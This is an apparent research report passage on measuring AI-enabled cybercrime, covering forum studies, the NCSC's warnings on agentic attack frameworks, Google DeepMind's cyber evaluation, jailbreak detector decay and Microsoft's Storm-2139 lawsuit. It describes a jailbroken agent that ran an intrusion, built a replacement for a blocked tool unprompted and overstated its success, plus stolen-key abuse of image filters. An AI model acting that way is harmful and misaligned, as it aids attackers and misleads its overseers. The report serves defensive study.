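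Some of this conflict probably arises because each source captures different people. People who give up after a few refusals leave short logs and are less likely to become attackers whose machines Talos examines, but they may complain on a forum, where Hughes and colleagues would find them. Safeguards could therefore discourage many beginners and still fail against most of the people who persist. To find out, a company would have to follow everyone who received a refusal and count how many eventually got what they wanted, from that company or elsewhere.

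Another set of recovered conversations shows that some attackers now do little of the work themselves. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Malbear Labs found an attacker's working folder unprotected on the internet. The folder held more than 70 transcripts from an agent running on a DeepSeek model with a very long jailbreak prompt, and none of them contained a refusal.

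The operator chose the targets, put three computers off limits and otherwise wrote messages as short as "Go on". The agent broke into the telecom company through a flaw that the software's maker fixed in August, then used two other flaws dating from 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to.

The transcripts are good evidence of a serious attack but weaker evidence of the damage. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records. Malbear does not say whether anyone checked this with the victims, or whether the attacker broke into all 13 other organisations on the target list. AI agents can be wrong about what they have achieved, so investigators should treat an agent's report of its own success much like a forum member's boast.

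### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through an attack, in the blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the frameworks were originally designed for red-teaming and that attackers were combining them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC named Artex as the framework getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

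The agency stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the frameworks gave them no new kind of tool. The frameworks made attacks faster, more thorough and cheap to run. In terms of the loss formula, AI mainly increased the number of attempts. Some of these attempts caused harm. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some interrupted services and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network.

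Dates explain much of the apparent conflict with the forum study:

- 10 July: Hughes and colleagues' data end.
- 22 September: Martin reports that nobody has yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes.
- 3 November: the NCSC's chief executive predicts an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts have not yet seen more exploitation of flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.
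- 24 November: the NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Both findings can be true because the forum data end at least seven weeks before the rise began. The findings also describe different things. Hughes and colleagues were looking for a major change in how cybercrime works, and wrote that AI was intensifying existing patterns without disrupting them. Faster attacks on old weaknesses fit that description quite well.

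The last two dates are harder to reconcile. Investigators may have needed several weeks to recognise what had happened in September and October, or attackers may have changed their tools without attacking more often. For example, if there are 1,000 attacks a month and the AI-assisted share grows from 5% to 20%, AI-assisted attacks quadruple while the total stays the same. Martin's article gives no figures for the rise, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

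Detection may also have played a part. The NCSC says the frameworks are "noisy", which makes them easy to spot. Once investigators know what Artex looks like, they will recognise more attacks that use it, whereas an AI-written phishing email leaves no such signature.

The attackers were partly different people, since Hughes and colleagues left out organised crime groups and governments, whereas the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex. In Britain, The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the NCSC had traced most nationally significant incidents to hostile governments. But governments are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because cheap models and resold accounts appeal most to people without much money, and reselling accounts is an established forum trade.

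New technology is probably also a cause, since the NCSC points to the frameworks and to capable open models. Automation has progressed quickly since an older NCSC forecast, which judged fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled attackers to stay involved. The telecom attack came close to such an attack, although the operator still chose the targets and the flaws were not new.

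It is unclear whether better models or better frameworks made the difference, because both changed at about the same time. Testers could find out by running the same framework against identical practice networks, once with an open model from early 2026 and once with a current one.

The remaining explanation is that forum monitoring misses real misuse, and some evidence from before the autumn supports this. Hughes and colleagues found no credible report of AI improving malware in forum posts up to December 2025, although hundreds of accounts were using Claude to develop malware for most of that year. Suppose that all 560 malware developers in Anthropic's data made something better than they could get for free, and that each had an independent 1% chance of leaving a post that researchers would find and believe. The chance of researchers finding no such post would have been only 0.4%. If each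 developer's chance were 0.1%, it would have been 57%.

Either few of the 560 gained much, or people who succeed rarely say so where researchers can see it. Anthropic's data can't show which is true, because they record what people asked Claude to do but seldom what happened next. But the forums clearly gave a poor idea of how many people were trying.

The difference in dates is the strongest explanation, though the difference in attackers and the activity that forums miss also contribute. The forum finding remains good evidence about open forums up to July 2026. A developer who cited it in December as proof that criminals get little from AI agents would be relying on data from before the frameworks spread.

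### Are laboratory tests a poor guide to crime?

Hughes and colleagues point out that most empirical academic work on AI and cybercrime consists of laboratory simulations, in which security researchers jailbreak models to see what the models can do. They call such work "a poor guide" to what criminals will adopt. Experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that most forum members can't. A technique that works may also fail to make a criminal business more profitable, and it may cost more than the old scripts it would replace.

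Their example is Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Researchers have shown that it works, but criminals hardly use it because they have easier ways to break into computers.

Anthropic's logs give the argument some support. Tests had shown that models could help an attacker inside a victim's network, but only 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude to move through one. A prediction of criminal use based only on the models' abilities would have been higher.

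In autumn 2026, by contrast, investigators saw a pattern in real attacks that tests had shown a few months earlier. In the summer's laboratory incidents, most models got in through basic weaknesses such as exposed login details. By November, the NCSC was warning organisations that AI could find a forgotten key within minutes. The frameworks behind the rise also began as tools for professional testers, before attackers took them over.

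One correct warning doesn't show that tests predict crime reliably, and people tend to remember Artex and forget the techniques that criminals never adopted. But the comparison with Rowhammer suggests checking whether a technique, like these frameworks, comes ready to use, runs on cheap models and attacks weaknesses that many organisations have. A test is a better guide to crime if the testers report what each successful break-in cost and how much expert help the model needed.

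In red-teaming, failure can be more informative than success. If experts can't get a model to do something with its safeguards off, a forum beginner using the same model probably can't either, at least until someone builds better tools around it. If the experts succeed, developers still don't know whether criminals will try it. On forums, finding an example can be more informative than finding none, because a detailed, working example shows that people want a technique and can use it, while a lack of posts could have several explanations.

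The dispute is partly about what tests are for. Hughes and colleagues want to know what criminals are adopting, and for that purpose they are right to prefer evidence from criminals. But a developer has to make release decisions before any criminal has used the model. Forum evidence comes later, when people may already have downloaded the model.

### Disasters too rare for forums to show

Some kinds of misuse, such as making biological weapons, might happen once or never but could kill a great many people. Very few people would want to make such a weapon, and they would have good reason not to discuss it on a forum about stolen cards and fake accounts. Usage logs might catch an attempt if the person used a monitored service, but an attack investigation would come too late to prevent the deaths.

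Developers can't rank dangers by how often they occur. Suppose criminals use AI to commit 10,000 frauds a year, each costing the victim $1,000, and there is also a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The frauds would cost $10 million a year, while the expected cost of the disaster would be $100 million a year.

| | Expected events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
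|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Disaster | 0.001 | $100 billion | $100 million |

Suppose frauds are ten million times as frequent as a disaster, but the disaster has ten times the expected cost. Someone counting forum posts would find plenty about the frauds and probably nothing about the disaster, and would wrongly rank the frauds as the greater risk.

The result depends on how many frauds occur and how likely the disaster is. With 100,000 frauds a year the two costs would be equal, and with a million the frauds would cost ten times as much. If the chance of the disaster were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, its expected cost would fall to $1 million. Frequent crimes can therefore deserve more attention than rare disasters, but only comparing their costs can show whether they do.

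Developers also need to know how much risk their own model adds. In this example, a model that increased the number of frauds by 10% would add $1 million a year to expected losses. A model that raised the yearly chance of disaster by 10%, from 0.1% to 0.11%, would add $10 million. Neither change would be visible in a year without a disaster.

Waiting for evidence would not help much. If the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.1%, the chance of going 20 years without one is 98%. If the risk is ten times as high, the chance is still 82%. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore barely help distinguish between the two risk levels, and by then today's models would be long out of date.

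Tests are useful here because they don't require anyone to attempt the crime. Testers could measure uplift directly by comparing people who use a model with people who have only textbooks and a search engine, as both groups try the difficult steps with harmless substitutes for dangerous materials.

It would not show that the yearly risk is 0.1%, or any other figure, because the risk also depends on how many people want to cause such a disaster, what materials they can get and whether someone stops them. The realism objection applies to these tests too, since a person who completes one step in a well-equipped laboratory might fail at the next one in a garage. But within months, victims' reports and forum complaints can correct a test that exaggerates the danger of fraud, whereas the first evidence to correct a test for biological weapons might be an attack.

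## How does forum evidence become tests and safeguards?

Forum evidence mostly shapes tests and safeguards indirectly. Google DeepMind has published the fullest example of turning real misuse into tests, but its researchers worked mainly from Gemini users' activity and investigations of break-ins. Researchers have also used public jailbreak prompts to study how quickly jailbreak detectors go out of date. The best-documented effect of outside monitoring on a developer is a Microsoft lawsuit.

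### From 12,000 misuse attempts to 50 challenges

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) examines how much AI could reduce the cost of a cyberattack. The Google DeepMind team proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

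To choose the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The records of AI misuse covered how advanced hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. The team added a public list of major cyber incidents, along with reports on real break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Fraudsters and beginners, who write much of the material on open forums, would rarely appear in these sources.

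The team picked seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of other people's traffic, two ways of attacking websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting), and attacks on previously unknown software flaws.

Next, the team looked for bottlenecks, which it defined as phases that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Ten security experts at Google estimated the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They assumed that a Google security expert of average skill would do the work without AI. The team valued that person's time at $500,000 a year and added other expenses.

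| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing malware and other tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Achieving the goal, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing it | 2 | 3.2% |

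The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. Each share limits how much AI can save on that part of an attack. A model that halved the cost of preparing tools would make the average attack about 18% cheaper, while making installation free would save only 3%.

The team then chose 50 challenges that tested the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The security company Pattern Labs had written them and kept them private, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a practice system with at most 30 commands.

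Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% of those on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed.

Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) stress in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, their summary for general readers, that other evaluations often overlook how attackers hide and stay inside a network. The model did relatively well at hiding, which matters most during installation and remote control. Those two phases made up less than 10% of the cost in the expert survey, so even a perfect assistant would save attackers little money in them. But help with hiding could still benefit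 attackers a great deal, because an attack that defenders notice early may fail even if it cost little.

The last step was to combine the results into a "cost differential score", based on measures such as time saved, success rate and the expertise required. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings, but no numerical score. Success rates are hard to convert into money. A model that solves 40% of tasks does not make them 40% cheaper, and it might save an attacker nothing if they have to find and fix the failures.

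An evaluator could apply the same steps to fraud but would need new numbers, because the team selected the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact and assumed the attacker was a highly paid expert. A forum fraudster is more likely to get stuck passing account checks or getting the money out, and the table has no phase for either.

### What later Google models score

Google has since used a version of the benchmark on more capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes tests of a later Google model on eight challenges based on the framework, covering gathering information, developing tools, using tools and avoiding detection. The model crossed Google's early-warning threshold for cyber uplift but did not reach the critical level it is meant to warn of. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports the same result for Gemini 3.1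 Pro.

By the end of 2026, Google DeepMind was reporting results on newer tests, and the highest scores in its comparison for the Gemini 4 generation were 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro, 70.7% on CWE-Bench v2 and 51.3% on WebExploitBench. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) had tested a specialised model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, on hundreds of real software flaws and on a separate evaluation of critical flaws that are hard to find.

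These percentages cannot be compared directly with 11 out of 50 because the tasks are different, but they show that Gemini 2.0 Flash's result does not indicate how well current models perform. They do not measure what an attack would now cost, and it is unclear whether Google still estimates the cost of each step.

### Turning a forum request into a test

Forum members often want bots that pass as human. Hughes and colleagues describe requests for programs that browse online marketplaces less robotically, and questions about how to run social-media accounts without getting them flagged. An evaluator could turn this demand into a test with steps similar to Google's.

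The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, recommends stating in advance what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how skilled the attacker is. For the bots, the plan might look like this:

- **Harm:** People use fake accounts to sell followers, collect advertising money or promote scams. The evaluator picks accounts that promote a fake investment, because victims lose money that someone could count.
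- **User:** One person who has run fake accounts before but can't program, with up to £300 a month for tools. Forum posts suggest that experienced people get more out of AI than beginners do.
- **Baseline without AI:** Bot operators already buy automation software, use pre-written text, vary the timing of their posts and do some of the work by hand. The comparison group gets all of this. Comparing AI with someone who types every message would exaggerate the uplift.
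- **Costly steps:** People who investigate fake accounts for a living estimate the hours needed to open accounts, write posts, answer messages and replace banned accounts. If answering messages takes 40% of the time and writing posts takes 5%, a test of post-writing would measure the wrong skill.
- **Task:** Each operator runs 100 accounts for 30 days on a closed copy of a social network with its own bot detection. Paid volunteers, who know that some accounts are fake, talk to them and ask awkward questions. The questions matter because a forum member said that complicated ones exposed AI chat fraud.
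- **Measure of success:** An account passes if it is still active after 30 days and most volunteers who talked to it thought it was human. The evaluator then calculates what each of these accounts cost:

cost per passing account = (tools + hours × hourly wage) ÷ accounts that pass

The test needs four groups to separate the effect of the new model from that of AI in general. These results are invented, with labour at £5 an hour:

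| What the operator uses | Tools | Hours | Accounts that pass | Cost per passing account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation software only | £200 | 100 | 40 | £17.50 |
| The same, plus a downloadable model | £240 | 60 | 45 | £12.00 |
| The same software, plus the new model with safeguards | £260 | 56 | 45 | £12.00 |
| The same software, plus the new model without safeguards | £260 | 32 | 60 | £7.00 |

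In this example, the new model with its safeguards gives operators nothing they could not get from a free download. Without safeguards, it would cut their costs by a further 42%, so the developer would have good reason to protect those safeguards and watch for jailbreaks. The evaluator should decide before the test how large a saving would matter, to avoid choosing a threshold that suits the result.

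The test would need many operators in each group, because one operator's 100 accounts are not independent results. The detection software might spot that operator's pattern and remove them all at once. Cheaper accounts also do not necessarily lead to proportionally more victims. If every operator runs more bots, people may become more suspicious, and romance fraudsters on the forums already complain of this. The test therefore estimates only the cost of making more attempts, which is one part of the expected loss.

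The forum posts helped the evaluator choose which harm to test, which baseline to use and which awkward questions to ask. They could not supply reliable figures for hours or success rates, so the evaluator has to run the test to measure these.

### How quickly do jailbreak detectors go out of date?

Companies can use a separate program called a detector to check users' messages for jailbreaks before the model answers. A detector is much quicker to retrain than a large model, so a company can update it more often. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these updates matter.

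Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for prompts that worked. The rest came mainly from Shen and colleagues' collection, which needed a lot of cleaning. Piet and colleagues kept about 900 of its 2,674 distinct prompts. Many of those they discarded were role-play scenarios that worked for only one purpose.

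A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When detectors were set to wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, the detector that was never updated missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole test, and one retrained weekly missed 0.3%.

The retraining needed no new human labels. Each week the detector labelled the latest messages itself, and the team trained it on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as having people label everything, but less well when the detector started with only a week of human-labelled data. Even at a looser setting, with three false alarms per 1,000 harmless requests, it then missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, compared with 0.2% when people provided the labels.

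Error rates would probably be higher in real use. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks reused one of 76 prompts from JailbreakChat with a different harmful request attached, so a detector could recognise a prompt it had seen the week before. The team chose how often each prompt appeared by assuming that half of users pick the most popular prompts and half pick those gaining votes fastest. Real users do copy popular prompts, but nobody checked these proportions against usage logs.

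The detector did badly on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were not in the data. Of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

A second method, which the researchers call active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It starts with a message that got a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the message. The method wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts to new techniques.

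Even a low rate of false alarms matters when jailbreaks are rare. If 1,000 of a million messages contained a jailbreak, the weekly detector would catch about 997 and wrongly flag about 999 harmless messages, so about half of its alarms would be false. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten would be false. A company that banned every flagged account would ban many innocent people.

These results suggest that forum monitoring has a limited role in keeping detectors up to date. A company can retrain its detector on its own traffic as long as jailbreaks change slowly. Public prompts are more useful when the company is first building the detector and needs labelled examples, and when an unfamiliar technique appears. The study did not test how much earlier forum monitoring would reveal such a technique.

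It also covered only single messages with general-purpose jailbreaks, written by people who were not trying to fool the detector. The attackers Cisco Talos studied often needed only a simple assurance, very different from the long prompts of 2023. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research, but it is unknown whether either company uses the method.

### Do complaints show that safeguards work?

Hughes and colleagues think safeguards hold beginners back, partly because forum members complained from late 2024 onwards that jailbreaks soon stopped working. Members also reported that DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than American ones. Many turned to jailbreaking downloaded models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes, although these models were slower and less useful.

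In 2026, forum members shared more elaborate jailbreaks for mainstream models than before. Hughes and colleagues infer from this that the companies' defences were fairly successful. Even a safeguard that eventually fails has some effect if it makes people work harder to get the same answer.

Complaints are convincing evidence that safeguards hindered some people, but a poor measure of how strong those safeguards are. Someone with a working prompt has little to complain about. Companies can also read public forums, so a prompt posted there may stop working sooner than one shared only within a small group. If complaints decline, safeguards may have become weaker, or people may have given up and downloaded a model instead.

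Researchers could measure the lifetime of jailbreaks directly. They would record when each prompt appeared, test it daily on the current model with the same questions, and note when its success rate fell below a threshold, such as half its starting value. They would need to report the longest-lasting prompts as well as the median lifetime. If two prompts fail after five and seven days and a third still works after 60, the median is seven days, but a determined user who finds the third can use it for at least 60.

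In 2023 tests by Shen and colleagues, prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 in March still worked almost as well in June. If prompts now typically stop working after a week, safeguards have improved a lot. But the comparison is rough, and the one-week figure comes from forum members' impressions.

### Can prices measure safeguards?

Hughes and colleagues also suggest tracking what sellers charge for services that get around safeguards. If safeguards work, sellers should need more skill or time, and prices should rise. Their example is a 2023 advertisement for nudification at $1 a picture, $8 for ten, $40 for 50 or $75 for 90. If the seller had paying customers, that would suggest some people could not easily make such pictures themselves.

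Even in this one advertisement, a picture costs $1 on its own, 80 cents in packs of ten or 50, and 83 cents in the largest pack. A researcher would have to compare the same quantity and quality every time. Advertised prices can also differ from what people pay. The tests of criminal chatbots in 2023 showed that expensive services were often worse than cheap ones.

A larger problem is that prices change for reasons unrelated to safeguards:

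| What changes | Likely effect on price | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards get stronger and sellers' costs rise | Up | Down |
| More people want the service | Up | Up |
| More sellers compete | Down | Up |
| Customers find a free alternative | Down | Down |

A price rise supports the idea that safeguards work, but only if sales fall at the same time. Police raids could also cause prices to rise and sales to fall. Forum advertisements rarely show sales, although payment records sometimes show some of them.

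Stronger safeguards could even lower the price. If a company blocks most jailbreaks and customers switch to free downloadable models, the remaining sellers may cut prices to keep customers. Other forces also affect prices. In 2026, forum members reported falling prices for ordinary coding work, as AI made it quicker and more people competed for it. A researcher who saw cheaper malware in the same period could not tell whether safeguards had failed or programmers were charging less.

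Prices are more useful when a company strengthens its safeguards on a known date, because researchers could then compare services that depend on that company's model with similar services that use another model. Suppose the average price rises from $1.00 to $1.50 for the first group and from $1.00 to $1.20 for the second. The general trend would account for 20 cents of the first group's increase, and the new safeguards might account for the other 30. The safeguards' true effect could be larger, because customers who leave the first model may push up prices for services that use the second.

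A seller's costs also depend on whether the seller pays for the model. Cheap access may mean that customers' accounts are easy to steal, even if the model reliably refuses harmful requests. Account theft was central to Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139.

### Storm-2139

According to Microsoft, its security staff discovered in July 2024 that someone had stolen a customer's API key for an image generator and was using it to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. Staff cancelled the key, then saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board known for hateful material. They escalated the problem, and the company-wide response led to the lawsuit.

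Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used stolen keys and its own software to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, where Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and made thousands of harmful images. Some members allegedly built the tools, others supplied them to customers, and the customers made the images. Three newly identified users had gained access illegally but did not appear to have made images that broke Microsoft's rules. Counting everyone with stolen access would have overstated the number of people making abusive images.

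Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. A court allowed it to seize a website the group depended on, and the case became public in January 2025. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members then speculated about one another's identities on channels the company was monitoring. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members, and one email claimed that a service selling stolen access had more than 3,500 users. The sender may have been a rival or a suspect, so the figure is no more reliable than a seller's own claim.

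In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It says tips helped identify the people it sued. The lawsuit produced some of the forum evidence that later supported it, because people talked more once under pressure.

Microsoft also says it strengthened its safeguards in response to the incident. By studying the prompts and images, its investigators learned how users had evaded the filters. The message board helped show that the problem was widespread, but usage records were probably more important for fixing the filters.

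The evidence for a link between outside monitoring and a developer's action varies by case. In the table, "stated" means the developer has described the link, "probable" means the evidence points to one, and "unknown" means the action could easily have had another cause.

| Developer's action | What outside monitoring contributed | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's company-wide response and lawsuit | More stolen keys on a message board | Stated |
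| Microsoft naming four defendants | Members' talk and tips after the first filing | Stated |
| Microsoft strengthening its filters | Evidence that the abuse went beyond one stolen key | Probable |
| Google confirming that Xanthorox misused its models | Trend Micro's test of the criminal chatbot | Stated |
| OpenAI's apparent defence against well-known jailbreaks in late 2023 | Prompts on public websites, which OpenAI could also have found in its own logs | Unknown |
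| Google DeepMind's 50 challenges | Possibly some forum material within Mandiant's research on attackers | Unknown |

The stated links all concern investigations and enforcement. No developer in these cases says that a forum post led it to create a capability test. This may be because the response to a stolen key on a message board is obvious, whereas a developer has to design a test before it can act on a request for a human-like bot.

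The effect of the Storm-2139 case on abuse is harder to establish. Microsoft cites the group's infighting as evidence that legal action disrupts and deters such networks. The infighting shows that members were worried, but to show that the lawsuit reduced harm, Microsoft would need to compare the number of abusive images made before and after it, including images made with other companies' models.

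## What do ethics and law allow researchers to do?

Researchers can usually read and copy public forum posts without breaking the law, and ethics committees often let them do so without the members' consent. Difficulties start when researchers talk to members, pay them, use stolen data or pass on what they found. A legal project can still do harm, for example by exposing a teenager who once asked a foolish question on a hacking forum.

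Three documents cover most of the ethical and legal decisions researchers face. The British Society of Criminology's *Statement of Ethics*, revised in 2015, sets out principles for criminologists but leaves the decisions to them. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the ethics of medical research to computer security. Under its principles, researchers should respect people's choices, weigh benefits against harms, distribute the burdens of research fairly and obey the law. The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) explains how federal criminal law applies to security companies that use criminal forums. It has no legal force and does not cover state law, civil claims or the laws of other countries.

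### Reading without consent

Forum members have not agreed to take part in research, and researchers could hardly ask them all. The Dread study covered 50,761 accounts, most of which were active only briefly. Asking can also be intrusive. The British Sociological Association's *Researching online forums* describes a member of an email support group who was so tired of researchers' requests that they refused to "open up" online to be "dissected". On a criminal forum, members asked for consent would also learn that someone was watching, and they might say less or leave.

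The British Society of Criminology expects researchers to get consent except in exceptional circumstances, which can include the importance of the topic but not the difficulty of getting access. The society accepts that posts on public forums may be in the public domain, but it wants researchers to question how public they really are and to protect people's identities.

Hughes and colleagues cite these guidelines as allowing researchers to waive consent for publicly accessible communities, particularly when they study collective behaviour. The society's text is more cautious and contains no general waiver for public websites. Going ahead without consent still seems reasonable, because the researchers reported general patterns and did not try to identify anyone. But that decision rests on their own judgement of the risks, which their department's ethics committee approved.

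American rules on research with human subjects apply when a researcher interacts with people or obtains identifiable private information about them. Researchers who only read public posts could argue that they do neither. Dittrich and colleagues think researchers should instead ask whether the work could harm anyone, including people who are not its subjects. On a criminal forum, those people include victims whose passwords and card numbers members post.

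Some criminologists think consent rules are too strict for this kind of work. Calvey argues that covert research has a legitimate place in criminology and that ethical safeguards can stifle it. Pickering, Roth and Webber write that society may see criminals as fair targets for research, but research ethics gives them rights as participants. Forum researchers have another reason for caution because they often can't tell who is a criminal, as the posts on nulled.io showed.

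### Joining under a false name

The Dread researchers did not need accounts, but many forums show posts only to members. According to the Department of Justice, joining under an invented name is not in itself a federal crime, as long as the forum's operators granted the access and the researcher doesn't use the name to commit fraud or another crime. Taking a real person's identity without permission or posing as a government official can lead to criminal charges or a lawsuit.

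Legality also depends on how the researcher gains access to the forum. Logging in with a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in the site could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It is less clear whether breaking a forum's own rules about who may enter violates the act, and the department cites conflicting court decisions.

Using a false identity is harder to justify ethically than reading an open page, because the researcher deceives people to get information those people meant to keep from outsiders. The British Society of Criminology allows covert research where the ends might justify the means, citing research that exposed racism as an example. It wants researchers to seek advice first, for instance from their university's ethics committee. Academics can avoid inventing a persona by borrowing an account from a security company, as Mischinger and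 colleagues did, but they may still benefit from deception.

### Asking questions and gaining trust

By asking forum members questions, researchers can learn why someone gave up on a chatbot or whether a piece of AI-written malware ever worked, rather than guess. But their questions also change the forum. If a researcher asks whether anyone has used a certain model for ransomware, the replies may give other members ideas, and the next team to copy the forum may count the thread as evidence of criminal interest.

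The Department of Justice says that asking general questions on underground forums carries only a marginal legal risk, but that the risk is much greater for posts that seem to ask someone to commit a crime. Police also watch these forums and may be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal. The department therefore advises organisations to write down their plans, keep records of what their staff do, have lawyers approve the rules and get to know the local FBI office beforehand.

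The greatest legal risk comes from trying to win members' trust. Someone who gives technical advice about malware, knowing it will help members break into a network, could be guilty of aiding the crime if they go ahead. Agreeing that a crime should take place can amount to conspiracy. Some forums make newcomers prove themselves by supplying malware or stolen data, or by helping with a crime. The department tells practitioners never to provide true and useful information that could advance a crime. Researchers who follow this advice will be shut out of some of the most exclusive forums, which are already underrepresented in the data.

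Bossi and colleagues propose using AI agents to question forum members, which would make these limits harder to follow. A helpful agent might answer a technical question, and it can send many messages before anyone notices. A cautious team would have a person approve every message.

None of the forum studies by Hughes, Dupont and Sundriyal involved posting by the researchers, unlike the undercover work of some security analysts.

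### Buying a criminal tool

Testing a criminal chatbot usually means paying a criminal for it. Lin and colleagues justified this by arguing that the benefits to society far outweighed a small increase in the risk of harm, and they cited *The Menlo Report* and earlier studies that had bought illegal services. Their university's ethics board approved the project, and its counsel helped them write rules for dealing with sellers. The researchers did not buy from sellers who provided free samples, and did not try to identify any sellers.

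They also wrote that the purchases complied with guidance on sting operations, but they did not explain how that guidance applies to a university. Approval from an ethics board does not make a purchase legal.

At the advertised prices, buying each of the nine services the researchers obtained once, and paying each of the three sellers who sent nothing once, would have cost less than $900 in total. A month of WormGPT cost €109, about 0.4% of the payments the researchers traced to its seller. The purchases therefore did little to support the trade, and the researchers learned from them that some expensive products were poor or did not exist. The case for buying weakens as more researchers and companies do it, because together they could become a significant share of a small seller's customers.

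The Department of Justice says that buying malware or details of a software flaw is not generally illegal for someone without criminal intent. It gives two exceptions:

- **Interception tools:** Possessing software designed mainly to intercept communications secretly can be a crime in itself. The department advises contacting the police before buying anything that might qualify.
- **Banned sellers:** Knowingly paying a designated terrorist group is a crime, and US sanctions forbid dealings with certain people and organisations in countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia.

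Sanctions are a particular problem on forums because sellers hide their identities. A buyer who did not know that the seller was under sanctions is unlikely to face criminal charges but could still face a civil penalty, which does not require proof that the buyer knew. Checking usernames against the sanctions list would miss any seller using an unlisted name. Researchers can avoid paying by asking for a free trial, as Lin and colleagues did, or by asking the police or the company behind the model for help.

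### Using leaked data

The strongest reason for using a leaked forum database is that the information is already available, including to criminals. But the members did not agree to its release, researchers who copy and analyse it may add to the harm, and those who pay for it also reward the thief.

In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) examined more than 20 papers that used such data. They found that existing guidance did not cover all the problems researchers had met, and that the papers dealt with ethics inconsistently or not at all.

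Later writers agree that research is not ethical just because it is legal. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) discusses studies of sexual behaviour that used data stolen from Ashley Madison, a dating website. These studies appear lawful, because the researchers had no part in the hack and the data were already public. Boustead and Herr, in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, recommend considering how the data first became public. *Ethical conundrums* (2025), a case study of hacked data on far-right extremists, concludes that researchers can sometimes use such material ethically if they keep re-examining the problems it raises.

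How researchers use the data also matters. Hoheisel and colleagues did not classify the private messages in the nulled.io leak, which limited their findings but was less intrusive than fully analyzing the conversations.

People who buy back their own company's stolen data may find other victims' records mixed in. The Department of Justice advises them to set these records aside unread and promptly contact the police or the rightful owner.

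### Quoting members and naming forums

Quotations let readers judge the evidence for themselves, but a reader can often find the author of a post by searching for its exact words. The main forum studies handled this differently:

| Study | Usernames | Quotations | Names of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Replaced with labels | Altered | Left out |
| Dupont and colleagues | Replaced with similar names | Printed | Named |
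| Sundriyal and colleagues | Left out | None that could identify anyone | Named |
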